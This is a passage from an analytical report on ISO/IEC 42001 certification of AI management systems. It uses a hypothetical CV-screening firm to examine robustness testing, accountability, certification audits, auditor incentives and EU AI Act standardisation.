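TP is the number of correct yeses, FP the number of wrong yeses and FN the number of wrong noes. Suppose 100 applicants for a job are suitable. One version of the CV-screening system recommends 80 of them, along with 20 unsuitable people, and misses the other 20 suitable applicants. Its F1 score is 160/200, or 0.80. Another version recommends only 67 people, all of them suitable, and misses 33. Its F1 score is 134/167, which is also about 0.80. An employer short of time might prefer the second version, even though it misses 13 more suitable applicants. Annex B leaves the choice of metric and the required value to the organisation, which should consider the expectations of interested parties and how well existing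 methods without AI perform. For example, the CV-screening firm might measure how often two human recruiters agree about the same CV before deciding how consistent its system has to be.

Monitoring matters because a system can get worse without anybody changing it. According to the guidance on A.6.2.6, the incoming data can drift away from what the system handled before. After a wave of redundancies, for instance, many more good applicants would have a recent gap in their employment, which a test from the previous year would not reflect.

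The data control, A.7.4, covers the data a system runs on as well as its training data. The CV-screening firm could require that its software can read at least 98% of the words in a CV, and send scans that fall short to a recruiter. This would handle poor scans by organisational means, without making the ranking itself more robust. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 accepts such arrangements, in which case testing should measure how reliably the system detects the inputs it should hand over.

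### Two firms, two tests and two pass marks

Suppose the CV-screening firm has a competitor with a similar product. The CV-screening firm's customers hire for office jobs, and many applicants write in a second language, so the firm regards spelling mistakes as the main threat to robustness. The competitor also built its system with office CVs but has started selling to hospitals, so it worries more about unfamiliar occupations. Each firm designs a test for its main concern. All the numbers in the table are invented.

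| | CV-screening firm | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | Swap neighbouring letters in five words of each of 2,000 CVs and compare the scores before and after | Compare the system's choices with those of experienced recruiters, on 1,000 office CVs and 1,000 nursing CVs |
| **Pass mark, chosen in advance** | At most 5% of the CVs change by more than two points in a hundred | Agreement is at most 10 percentage points lower for nursing than for office jobs |
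| **Result** | 62 CVs change by more than two points, or 3.1% | Agreement is 84% for office jobs and 76% for nursing, a drop of 8 points |
| **Outcome** | Pass | Pass |
| **What the other firm's test would have found** | A drop of 19 points: fail | 220 CVs, or 11%: fail |

Neither firm has run the other's test, so neither knows what is in the last row. An auditor at the CV-screening firm finds that the risk assessment covers spelling mistakes and that the specification includes a matching requirement (A.6.2.2). The test plan and pass mark are dated before the first test run (A.6.2.4). A manager checked the result before release (A.6.2.5), and staff have repeated the test after every model replacement (A.6.2.6). The competitor's auditor finds an equally complete set of records about nursing CVs. If the rest of their management systems is also in order, both firms conform to ISO/IEC 42001.

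Conformity then shows that each firm identified a risk, chose a test and a limit for it, and followed its own procedure, as far as the auditor's sampled records show. The auditor has also seen records of a pass, but need not have run the test. Conformity does not establish that 5% or 10 points is good enough for applicants, or that either system can handle conditions its owner did not test. It also gives a hospital no reason to choose one firm over the other. The hospital would learn far more from the two test reports, which it would have to request.

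Auditors can still object to a test on some grounds. If the CV-screening firm's impact assessment mentioned hospitals as customers, its auditor could ask why no test covers nursing CVs. Clause 9 requires methods that give valid results, so the auditor could challenge a test that used ten CVs. The auditor could also challenge a pass mark that contradicted the firm's AI policy or risk criteria. These objections depend on an inconsistency or a flaw in the method, not on the pass mark being lenient.

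### What the testing standards add, and why both firms would still pass

More detailed testing standards exist or are being developed. They would improve both firms' tests but would not set a target result. The closest to the example is ISO/IEC 24029-3, which covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its draft describes both tests above in general terms. In the first, testers change the input in a known way, such as by swapping letters, and count how often the system fails. In the second, they measure the difference in performance between expected and unexpected conditions.

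For both kinds, the organisation must set a threshold before the assessment, taking into account the task, the context and good practice, and justify its choice in writing. The draft gives no threshold values. If the measured failure rate or drop is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust along that property". Under this wording, both firms could call their systems robust, each along the property it chose, and a looser threshold would make this easier. An organisation that sets no threshold at the start of a project must set one during development, in light of a baseline evaluation. It may therefore already know how well its system performs in normal conditions when it decides how much deterioration to allow.

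The draft would still improve on ISO/IEC 42001 alone. The draft requires a description of the system's intended domain and data that represent that domain. Testers must examine disturbances one at a time where possible and also in meaningful combinations, so the CV-screening firm would have to test spelling mistakes together with odd layouts if both were on its list. The firm must then keep testing in operation with the same thresholds, which makes it harder to loosen a limit quietly after release. For two of the more mathematical methods, ISO/IEC advise using the results only to compare models, not as an absolute measure of robustness. The wording may change, because in June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed the document as a draft, with voting closed.

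The two earlier parts of the series are already out. Part 1, a technical report by ISO/IEC (2021), gives an overview of assessment methods. Part 2, which ISO/IEC (2023) published in August of that year, covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a network. For example, a proof might show that a network that recognises a photograph of a dog will still recognise it if the picture is made slightly darker or lighter. An attempt at such a proof can succeed, produce a counterexample or remain inconclusive. Somebody still has to set the pass mark by deciding which property to prove and how much darker or lighter counts as "slightly".

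Formal methods are also hard to apply to large networks. The draft ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) explains that verifying even basic properties of deep neural networks takes a great deal of computation, so methods have to compromise. A method is sound if a property holds whenever the method reports that it does, and complete if it confirms every property that holds. Methods that simplify the network can be sound and handle larger networks, but may fail to confirm a property that holds. The CV-screening firm has a more basic problem, because these techniques analyse the inside of a model and the firm can only access the developer's model from outside.

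The 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems in general. Under TS 42119-2, the overview that ISO and IEC published in November 2025, testers list what could go wrong, rate how likely and how serious each problem is, and choose tests accordingly. They must follow an existing international standard for software test processes and another for test documentation. The overview adds two stages for AI, testing the quality of the data and testing the model, to the usual stages of software testing, such as testing single components and then the whole system. Where testing is not the best response to a risk, the overview allows an organisation to accept the risk or transfer it to somebody else instead. It prescribes how to choose and record tests but does not set a common pass mark.

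Part 3 covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation as complements to testing, and does not prescribe one approach for all AI systems. The vote on its first final draft ended in September 2025, and the draft went back to the committee in October. ISO/IEC registered a second final draft on 6 February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

The parts that would help the CV-screening firm most are further behind. Part 7 is meant to give guidance on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and would help with the problem of hidden instructions in CVs. ISO/IEC (2025) listed it as a newly registered project in April 2025. Part 8 is meant to cover generative AI systems that take in and produce text, such as the language model the firm relies on. In June 2026 ISO/IEC listed it at the same early stage, although a working group had prepared a draft. Until these documents appear, the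 firm must work out for itself how to apply general testing standards to a language model that somebody else controls.

### Accountability: who answers, and to whom

Accountability means that identifiable people must answer for decisions and their effects. According to Annex C, AI makes this harder because people who once answered for their own actions may now base those actions on the output of an AI system. A recruiter who rejects an applicant ranked 140th can blame the ranking, the CV-screening firm can blame the model, and the AI developer can reply that it never intended the model for screening CVs.

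| What must exist | What an auditor can check | What is left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Clause 5.3** Assigned responsibility for conformity with the standard and for reporting to top management, and for other relevant roles | Names, and whether those people have the authority they need | Who holds each role, and which other roles are relevant |
| **A.3.2** Defined and allocated roles and responsibilities for AI | Whether somebody is responsible for each risk the organisation has identified | Which roles it needs |
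| **A.3.3** A process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system | Whether staff know about the process, and what happened to earlier reports | Who investigates, and how quickly |
| **A.5.2 to A.5.5** A process for assessing impacts, and documented results for individuals, groups and societies | Whether the assessments exist, are up to date and feed into the risk assessment | The method, whom to consult, how long to keep results and which impacts are acceptable |
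| **A.10.2** Responsibilities allocated between the organisation, partners, suppliers, customers and third parties | Contracts and other records of who does what | How to divide the responsibilities |
| **A.10.3** A process to ensure that the use of suppliers' products fits the organisation's approach to responsible AI | Checks on suppliers, and tests of what they deliver | How much to demand of each supplier |
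| **A.10.4** An approach to responsible AI that considers customers' expectations and needs | Evidence that the organisation knows what its customers expect | Which expectations to meet |

Most of this accountability is internal. The objective of the control group containing A.3.2 and A.3.3 is to establish accountability "within the organization", and clause 5.3 requires designated staff to report to top management. According to the standard's introduction, a conforming organisation "can generate evidence" of its responsibility and accountability, but no clause gives an applicant a right to see that evidence.

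The two channels for complaints show the same priority. The process for reporting concerns under A.3.3 is mainly for employees and contractors, and Annex B lists eight functions it should fulfil, including confidential or anonymous reporting, qualified staff with powers to investigate, protection from reprisals and a response within an appropriate time. If the CV-screening firm followed this guidance, it would serve an engineer there who believes the system harms parents well. The parents would have to use the channel under A.8.3, which has only one sentence of guidance.

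Clause 5.3 and A.3.2 can still make a practical difference. Annex B suggests twelve areas that may need someone in charge, such as safety, human oversight, data quality and supplier relations. In the earlier example, nobody ran the career-gap test in June because the developer's notice went to an employee who had left. If the firm had assigned supplier notices to a role, not just to a person, the employee's successor would have inherited the task. An auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the list of risks with the list of roles.

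### Suppliers and customers

The AI developer supplies the model, the CV-screening firm uses it to rank applicants, and the employer decides whom to interview. Suppose a new version of the model lowers the scores of people with a career gap by eight points, the CV-screening firm does not test it, and an employer rejects everyone below the top twenty. All three organisations have then contributed to the applicants' loss.

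Under A.10.2, the CV-screening firm has to ensure that the parties have divided their responsibilities beforehand. In a sensible division, the developer would give 30 days' notice of a new version, the firm would run its career-gap test within that time, and employers would read a sample of CVs from lower down the list. The records would later show which party had failed to do its part. However, a division that left all the checking to employers, who know least about the system, could also satisfy the control.

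Under Annex B's guidance on control A.10.3, which covers suppliers, an organisation should require a supplier to take corrective action if its component does not perform as intended. Many firms lack the bargaining power to do this. A firm of 150 people can ask a large AI developer for corrective action but can hardly insist on it, so the firm may have to compensate for the fault in its own scoring or move to another supplier. The guidance also recommends obtaining adequate documentation from suppliers, which is difficult for the same reason.

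The CV-screening firm is itself a supplier to its customers. Under the guidance on A.10.4, it can treat a risk by giving customers appropriate information so that they can treat it themselves, such as a warning in the manual that recruiters should read beyond the top twenty CVs. On its own, this could become an easy way to pass on responsibility, but clause 8 requires the organisation to verify that its risk treatment is effective. An auditor could therefore ask whether the firm has checked how far down the list recruiters read. The firm could find this out from its own web page if it logs which CVs they open.

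### Impact assessment and ISO/IEC 42005

The controls in A.5 add to the impact assessment that clause 6 requires. The organisation must assess effects on individuals and societies separately, cover the system's whole life cycle, and keep the results for a defined period. Under the guidance, it should consider whether the system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, as a ranking of job applicants does. It should also take account of groups with specific protection needs, including workers, children, and elderly or disabled people, and consult experts or users where necessary. This would be a good reason for the CV-screening firm to speak to people who have returned to work after an illness, although the guidance does not specifically call for that.

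ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on AI system impact assessments, so it sets no pass mark. ISO/IEC 42001 is older and does not refer to it, so a firm can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without using it.

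## How certification is done and what it has been shown to achieve

Certifiers who audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 have to follow two other standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to certifiers of every kind of management system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds rules for certifying AI management systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces most of both standards.

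### Application and scope

The CV-screening firm would first tell the certifier what scope it wants, where its sites are, which processes it has outsourced and whether a consultant helped build its management system. The certifier reviews the application and must give reasons if it declines.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum scope, but ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the Statement of Applicability reflects this. The certifier must also check that the firm's risk assessment covers services that lie partly outside the scope, such as outsourced functions or shared computers. If the firm wanted to certify only its development office while a subsidiary ran the live rankings, the certifier would have good grounds to object. The firm could probably still leave out a separate chatbot for recruiters,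 because that is a different AI system.

Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the firm has any records it cannot show, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it can't do an adequate audit without them, the audit cannot take place until the firm grants access. Under the rule, the certifier judges what is adequate. An auditor might accept that no one at the firm can access the AI developer's model, but should be less willing to accept that the firm's own test results are secret.

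### Document review and the main audit

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, including the AI policy, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, and judge whether the firm is ready for stage 2. They write a report and point out anything that could become a nonconformity. The firm may need time to fix these problems, and the certifier can postpone or cancel stage 2.

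Stage 2 tests whether the firm does what its documents describe. Auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records, usually on site, although they may do part of this remotely. Under ISO/IEC 42006, they must also determine whether the firm has identified the controls it needs and achieved its AI objectives. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from the certifier LRQA lists "functional testing" of controls, committees, risk assessment and complaint handling. Such a test, for example sending in a trial complaint, can show whether a procedure works. According to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the audit is not a legal compliance audit.

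Auditors work from samples. Suppose the CV-screening firm requires a career-gap test after each of its 26 scoring revisions a year, and staff skipped two of the tests. An auditor who picks five revisions at random has about a 65% chance of missing both failures, calculated as (21 × 20)/(26 × 25). Checking 13 revisions would reduce this to 24%. Auditors can also choose which revisions to check, and a good one would look at the weeks when staff were on holiday. The certifier has to tell the client at the closing meeting that the evidence is a sample and therefore uncertain. The audit report must carry a similar disclaimer, but the certificate doesn't have to.

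### Nonconformities and the decision

For each nonconformity, the auditor records which requirement the firm has not met and the evidence for this. The auditor may not suggest the cause or a solution, because that would be consulting. The auditor also may not record a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement".

ISO/IEC 17021-1 classes a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results, and as minor if it does not. The auditor would probably call it minor if the firm missed one career-gap test in June but ran all the others, and major if nobody had ever run the test. Several minor nonconformities against the same requirement can also add up to a major one.

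Before granting a certificate, the certifier must verify that the firm has corrected any major nonconformity. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier only needs to accept the firm's plan to correct it, so a newly certified firm may still have known minor faults.

Someone who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision, based on the auditors' report and recommendation. The certificate names the organisation, its location, the scope, the standard and the expiry date. ISO/IEC 42006 adds the version of the Statement of Applicability and a notice that the certificate does not authorise anyone to label products, processes or services. An employer who wants to know which controls the CV-screening firm left out can use the version number to ask the firm for the right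 document.

### Surveillance, complaints and renewal

A certificate normally lasts three years. The first surveillance audit takes place within 12 months of the certification decision, the second in the following year, and a renewal audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system, but they always cover internal audits, management review, complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, they take about a third as long as the initial audit.

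In those three years, the AI developer would replace the CV-screening firm's underlying model about 12 times, and the firm would revise its scoring 78 times. The firm has to tell its certifier without delay about anything that may affect its ability to keep meeting the standard, including major changes to the management system and its processes. A new model may not count as such a change if the procedure for testing models stays the same. The certifier may therefore learn of most replacements only at the next audit, which makes the firm's own tests more important.

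Applicants have one route to the certifier, the complaints process that every certifier must operate. When a complaint concerns a certified firm, the certifier must consider whether the firm's management system is effective, and it may audit the firm at short notice. It suspends certification for persistent or serious failures, and withdraws it or narrows its scope if the firm does not resolve them in time. To complain, however, an applicant would have to know that the firm exists and who certified it. The certifier, the firm and the complainant decide together how much of the outcome to publish.

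### Auditors and audit time

Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. The auditor must also have completed 24 hours of relevant training and have recent experience auditing management systems. A team leader needs experience from at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, although three information security audits are enough until the end of 2027. This exception was probably unavoidable for such a new standard, but it means some team leaders will know information security much better than AI.

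Some knowledge can be spread across the team. Together, its members must know about machine learning, bias, data quality and impact assessment, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident to the relevant part of the management system. These requirements should enable the team to recognise a poor test of career gaps, but do not ensure that any member could build a better one.

Audit time depends on the organisation's role and how many of its people work on AI. The audit firm Sensiba's guide *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives the following numbers of auditor days, which it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006.

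| People working on AI | AI developer or provider | AI producer | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 6 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 9 | 13 | 17.5 |

A "producer" is responsible for the full life cycle of products that use AI. Contractors and part-time staff count in proportion to their hours. Suppose 40 of the CV-screening firm's 150 employees count and the firm has several roles. Its auditors would then have 11.5 days, or 92 hours if they work eight hours a day. Surve and colleagues split clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions, which would leave about 35 minutes for each. The auditors would also have to use the 92 hours to examine the controls from Annex A, hold meetings and write the report. This is enough time to check whether a procedure exists and look at some records, but it leaves little time for testing the ranking.

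### What one AI developer's certification covers

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in November 2024 and says it covers four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from Amazon and other developers; Amazon Q Business, which answers questions using a company's own documents; Amazon Textract, which extracts text from scans; and Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

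The list does not include Amazon Rekognition, which analyses images and can compare faces, or Amazon SageMaker, which customers use to build and train their own models. It also excludes the AI that Amazon uses in its shops, warehouses and recruitment. It is therefore accurate to say that AWS has a certified management system for four named services, but not that Amazon's AI is certified.

Bedrock also offers other companies' models. If the CV-screening firm used one of them through Bedrock, AWS's certification would cover how AWS manages Bedrock, but not how the other company trained the model, which data it used or how it tested for bias. For Amazon's own models, a list of services does not show whether the audit covered training the models or only running the service. A certificate has to state the type of activities covered, so a customer who cares about training should read that wording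 and ask AWS about anything it does not specify.

AWS also reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended with no findings. The audit assessed the management system, not how well the four services performed during the year. AWS was originally certified eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, when the AI-specific rules for auditors were not yet final.

### How many certificates exist

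The best source for a worldwide count is the ISO Survey, which reports how many certificates were valid at the end of each year. The 2025 edition is the first to include ISO/IEC 42001, according to *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement from Global ACI, the international organisation of accreditation bodies. The survey counts more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards it covers, including 1,611,729 for ISO 9001, 739,390 for the environmental standard ISO 14001 and 599,532 for the workplace safety standard ISO 45001.

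These headline totals put an upper limit on the number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, because they leave between 329,000 and 339,000 for all other standards together. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary of the previous edition, lists about 271,000 for the smaller standards, including 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. If none of these standards lost certificates, ISO/IEC 42001 and another newcomer to the survey, ISO 37301 on compliance management, had at most about 68,000 between them. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore made up at most about 2% of the certificates in the survey, and probably far less, because the older standards are likely to have grown.

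Comparisons between years need care. The reported number of ISO 9001 certificates rose 76%, from 837,978 in 2023 to 1,474,118 in 2024, probably more because of changes in who reported than because of new certifications. The consultancy Mesopartner describes the same problem in earlier editions of the survey. Some important certifiers in the United States, Britain, Japan and other countries did not take part in 2019, and some had reported certificates when ISO asked for sites.

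Reporting has improved since then. *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (Johnston, 2025) describes a central database that accreditation bodies set up and that certifiers must now fill. The 2025 survey counts only certificates from accredited certifiers. Accreditation for this standard is recent. In March 2026, BSI announced that it was the first certifier to hold it from all three of the American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies (BSI, 2026).

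### Outcomes under older standards

There is very little direct evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 certification makes AI systems safer or fairer. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications of language models and found that researchers had argued for most mechanisms without measuring their effects. Older management-system standards have a longer record, because researchers have been able to compare certified and uncertified firms over several years.

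Such comparisons must account for selection, since firms choose whether to seek a certificate. Suppose that 10% of well-run firms and 30% of badly run firms sell an unfair ranking system, and that certification changes nothing. If 80% of certified firms are well run, against 40% of the others, then 14% of certified firms will sell an unfair system, compared with 22% of uncertified ones. A buyer could still use the certificate as a sign of a better-run firm, but a government that required every firm to get one would not make unfair systems any less common.

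*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010), the best-known study of ISO 9001 and workers, used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California to compare those that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching removes differences that the researchers could observe, such as industry and size, but not differences in the quality of management, which could explain both why companies got certified and why they survived.

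The result is mildly encouraging for AI, since a quality standard did not make workplaces more dangerous and may have made them a little safer. But injuries are recorded in workers' compensation claims, which do not depend on the certifier or on the firm's own definition of harm. No comparable record exists for applicants whom a ranking system has treated unfairly, so a firm could treat applicants more unfairly for years without outsiders noticing, and researchers would have little to measure.

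In a second Californian study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than the ISO 9001 study. The inspectors checked the workplaces themselves for specific hazards and could impose penalties, so the closest equivalent for AI would be a regulator that tests ranking systems for unfairness. A certifier's audit of procedures is much less similar.

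The evidence on ISO 14001 is mixed. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,700 American facilities and, after trying to correct statistically for selection, found that certification improved compliance with air pollution law. *ISO 14001 Certification and Environmental Performance in Quebec's Pulp and Paper Industry* (Barla, 2007) followed 37 plants and found no reduction in suspended solids or waste water volume, and the effects differed between plants. The sample was small and from one industry, but Barla had monthly data and could follow each plant's discharges closely.

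Both studies are relevant because ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, lets organisations set many of their own objectives. The American facilities also faced legal limits on pollution, which gave their management systems a definite target. ISO/IEC 42001 might help similarly where a law or contract sets a clear limit on, for example, how much career gaps can affect scores. The American result gives less reason to expect improvement where the firm sets the limit itself.

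ISO/IEC 27001 is the older standard closest to ISO/IEC 42001. Research on its effects has mostly examined share prices and company finances, and rarely breaches. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Hsu, Wang and Lu, 2016) found no significant improvement in the performance of certified firms, but this does not show whether their security improved. Breaches are hard to study because many remain undiscovered or secret, and a certified firm with better logs may even report more of them. AI incidents would be hard to study for the same reasons, so researchers should not rely on the incidents that firms choose to report.

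### Certification for show

Averages can hide large differences in how seriously firms take a standard. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that some had adopted the standard largely as a ceremony, with documents and audits that had little connection to daily work. Nine cases are too few to show how common this is, but they show that a firm can pass an audit this way. That should worry anyone who relies on ISO/IEC 42001, because many of its requirements concern documents.

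Customers have some influence over how closely certified firms follow a standard. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed certified suppliers in China and found that they adjusted how closely they followed ISO 9000 standards to their customers' preferences and monitoring, and to the penalties they expected from them. If the same holds for AI, the CV-screening firm will follow its management system more closely when employers ask for test results than when they only ask whether it has a certificate. The applicants have no such influence because they are not the firm's customers.

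### When the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor

Certifiers depend on their clients' fees, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 identifies as a potential threat to impartiality. The rules on other conflicts of interest are strict. Certifiers may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits. Somebody who has advised a client should normally wait two years before auditing it. But a firm can still choose a certifier with a reputation for leniency, and a certifier may still worry that it will lose a client if its audit is severe.

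A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants. The law required these plants to have environmental audits, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. For about half of them, picked at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

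- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technicians returned to some of the plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more accurately under the new one, which suggests that incentives were a bigger problem than competence. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

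The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements or the pay. Observational evidence suggests that the source of payment matters in other settings too. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when one of them had visited the factory before, which is a reason to rotate auditors between clients.

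The incentive problem probably carries over to AI, because the CV-screening firm also chooses and pays its auditor, as vendors do under the Common Criteria. The size of the effect does not carry over, because an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mostly makes judgements, such as whether a risk assessment is adequate, whereas in Gujarat somebody with the same instrument could catch an auditor who wrote down a false reading. A lenient judgement is harder to detect than a false number and easier to defend. It may also be honest, so a high pass rate would not by itself prove that auditors were biased.

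Repeat checks would therefore work best on the parts of an audit that have a definite answer. A second team could draw a new sample of the firm's model replacements and see whether staff ran the career-gap test each time. If the firm has set a limit of one point in a hundred, the team could also rerun the test and check the result against that limit. Accreditation bodies could organise these checks without changing who pays, and could compare how often each certifier had missed something. Random assignment of auditors would be harder to introduce, because a firm that disliked its auditor could usually give up the certificate, whereas the plants in Gujarat were legally required to have an audit.

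## Why AI standards often stay high-level

Much of ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general. According to its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and organisations can combine existing frameworks, other standards and their own experience to find processes that suit their products. This is why the CV-screening firm and its competitor could choose different tests and pass marks. The passage does not explain why the standard takes this approach, or show whether it could have been more specific.

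The European Union's AI Act relies on standards to fill in what the law leaves open, and the European Commission has been asking for them since 2023. If these standards also stay general, a preference for flexibility is unlikely to be the only cause.

### How a standard gains legal effect under the AI Act

EU product law usually states what a product has to achieve and leaves the technical details to standards. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but gives no number and no test. A standard that fills this gap goes through four steps:

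1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that lists the legal requirements in need of standards. For the AI Act it covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.
2. JTC 21, a joint committee that the two organisations set up in June 2021, writes a draft. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers but do not draft.
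3. The national bodies comment on the draft and vote on it.
4. The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

After the fourth step, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because authorities then have to show that the system does not comply. Providers can also demonstrate compliance without following the standard.

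Most providers of high-risk systems may also assess their own conformity (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*). If a harmonised standard let the CV-screening firm choose its own pass mark, the firm could set a low one, declare that it had met it, and leave the authorities to prove that the mark was too low. Vague wording therefore does more damage in a harmonised standard than in a voluntary one without legal effect.

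In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explained that, under its checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible and objectively verifiable. About a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act against this checklist in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems. The reply does not specify whether the drafts had too little detail or too much, but the checklist's emphasis on precision suggests too little.

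### Why the Commission did not accept ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting this requirement, because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in what the management system is for.

ISO/IEC 42001 ties risk to the organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A fall in sales could be a serious risk to the CV-screening firm under the standard, but it would not count as one under the Act. The management system in ISO/IEC 42001 is also meant to help an organisation pursue its own AI objectives responsibly, while the one in Article 17 is meant for complying with the Act.

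JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), which CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. The standard now gives a presumption of conformity, which it did not when the European organisations approved it.

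The new standard may not be more specific about what matters most to applicants. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation that is "not specific to any sector". The announcement's claim that the standard "changes everything" is too strong. If the CV-screening firm follows the standard, authorities will presume that the firm meets Article 17, but the firm must still show that its ranking is accurate and robust enough under Article 15, for which no harmonised standard exists yet.

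### Missed deadlines and new dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk systems by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline, the Commission extends it to August 2025, and they miss that too |
| May 2026 | A draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, goes to the national bodies for comment |
| July 2026 | The EU amends the AI Act and postpones the rules for high-risk systems |
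| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 takes effect as the first harmonised standard under the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules begin to apply to uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | They begin to apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It also allows all small and medium-sized enterprises to meet the quality management requirement in a simplified way, an option previously limited to microenterprises. With 150 employees, the CV-screening firm would probably qualify.

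The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, lists the other requested standards as still under development. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the CV-screening system. Developers of these models can follow a code of practice, but it does not give a presumption of conformity.

The firm now has a year to prepare, and may have to start without a standard on accuracy or robustness. There are at least five possible reasons why such standards are hard to write, and they call for different remedies.

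### One text for every organisation and sector

A horizontal standard applies to all sectors and kinds of AI system, so it has to work for a hospital, a bank and a charity with a chatbot. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) argues that such a standard can require risk management, documentation and robustness tests, but cannot set performance thresholds that make sense everywhere. A miss rate that is acceptable for moderating online content would be unacceptable for supporting medical diagnosis. Logs that suffice for a shop's chatbot would not be enough for a forensic investigation of a police system.

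They add that AI is usually one component of a larger system. The harm from software that predicts equipment failures comes mainly from how technicians respond to its warnings, and frequent false alarms may lead them to ignore it. An unfair ranking of CVs likewise does more harm when recruiters open only the top twenty than when they read them all. A pass mark for the ranking alone would not reflect this difference.

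The breadth of AI standards explains why they lack pass marks better than it explains why they lack methods. Any system that gives a score could record which version of the model produced it, with little effort in a hospital or a shop. Bisconti and Galisai themselves want general standards to define the fields of a log, including the model's version, inputs and outputs. ISO/IEC 42001 could also have required systems to record the version, since writing that requirement takes no knowledge of recruitment.

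### Drafting by consensus

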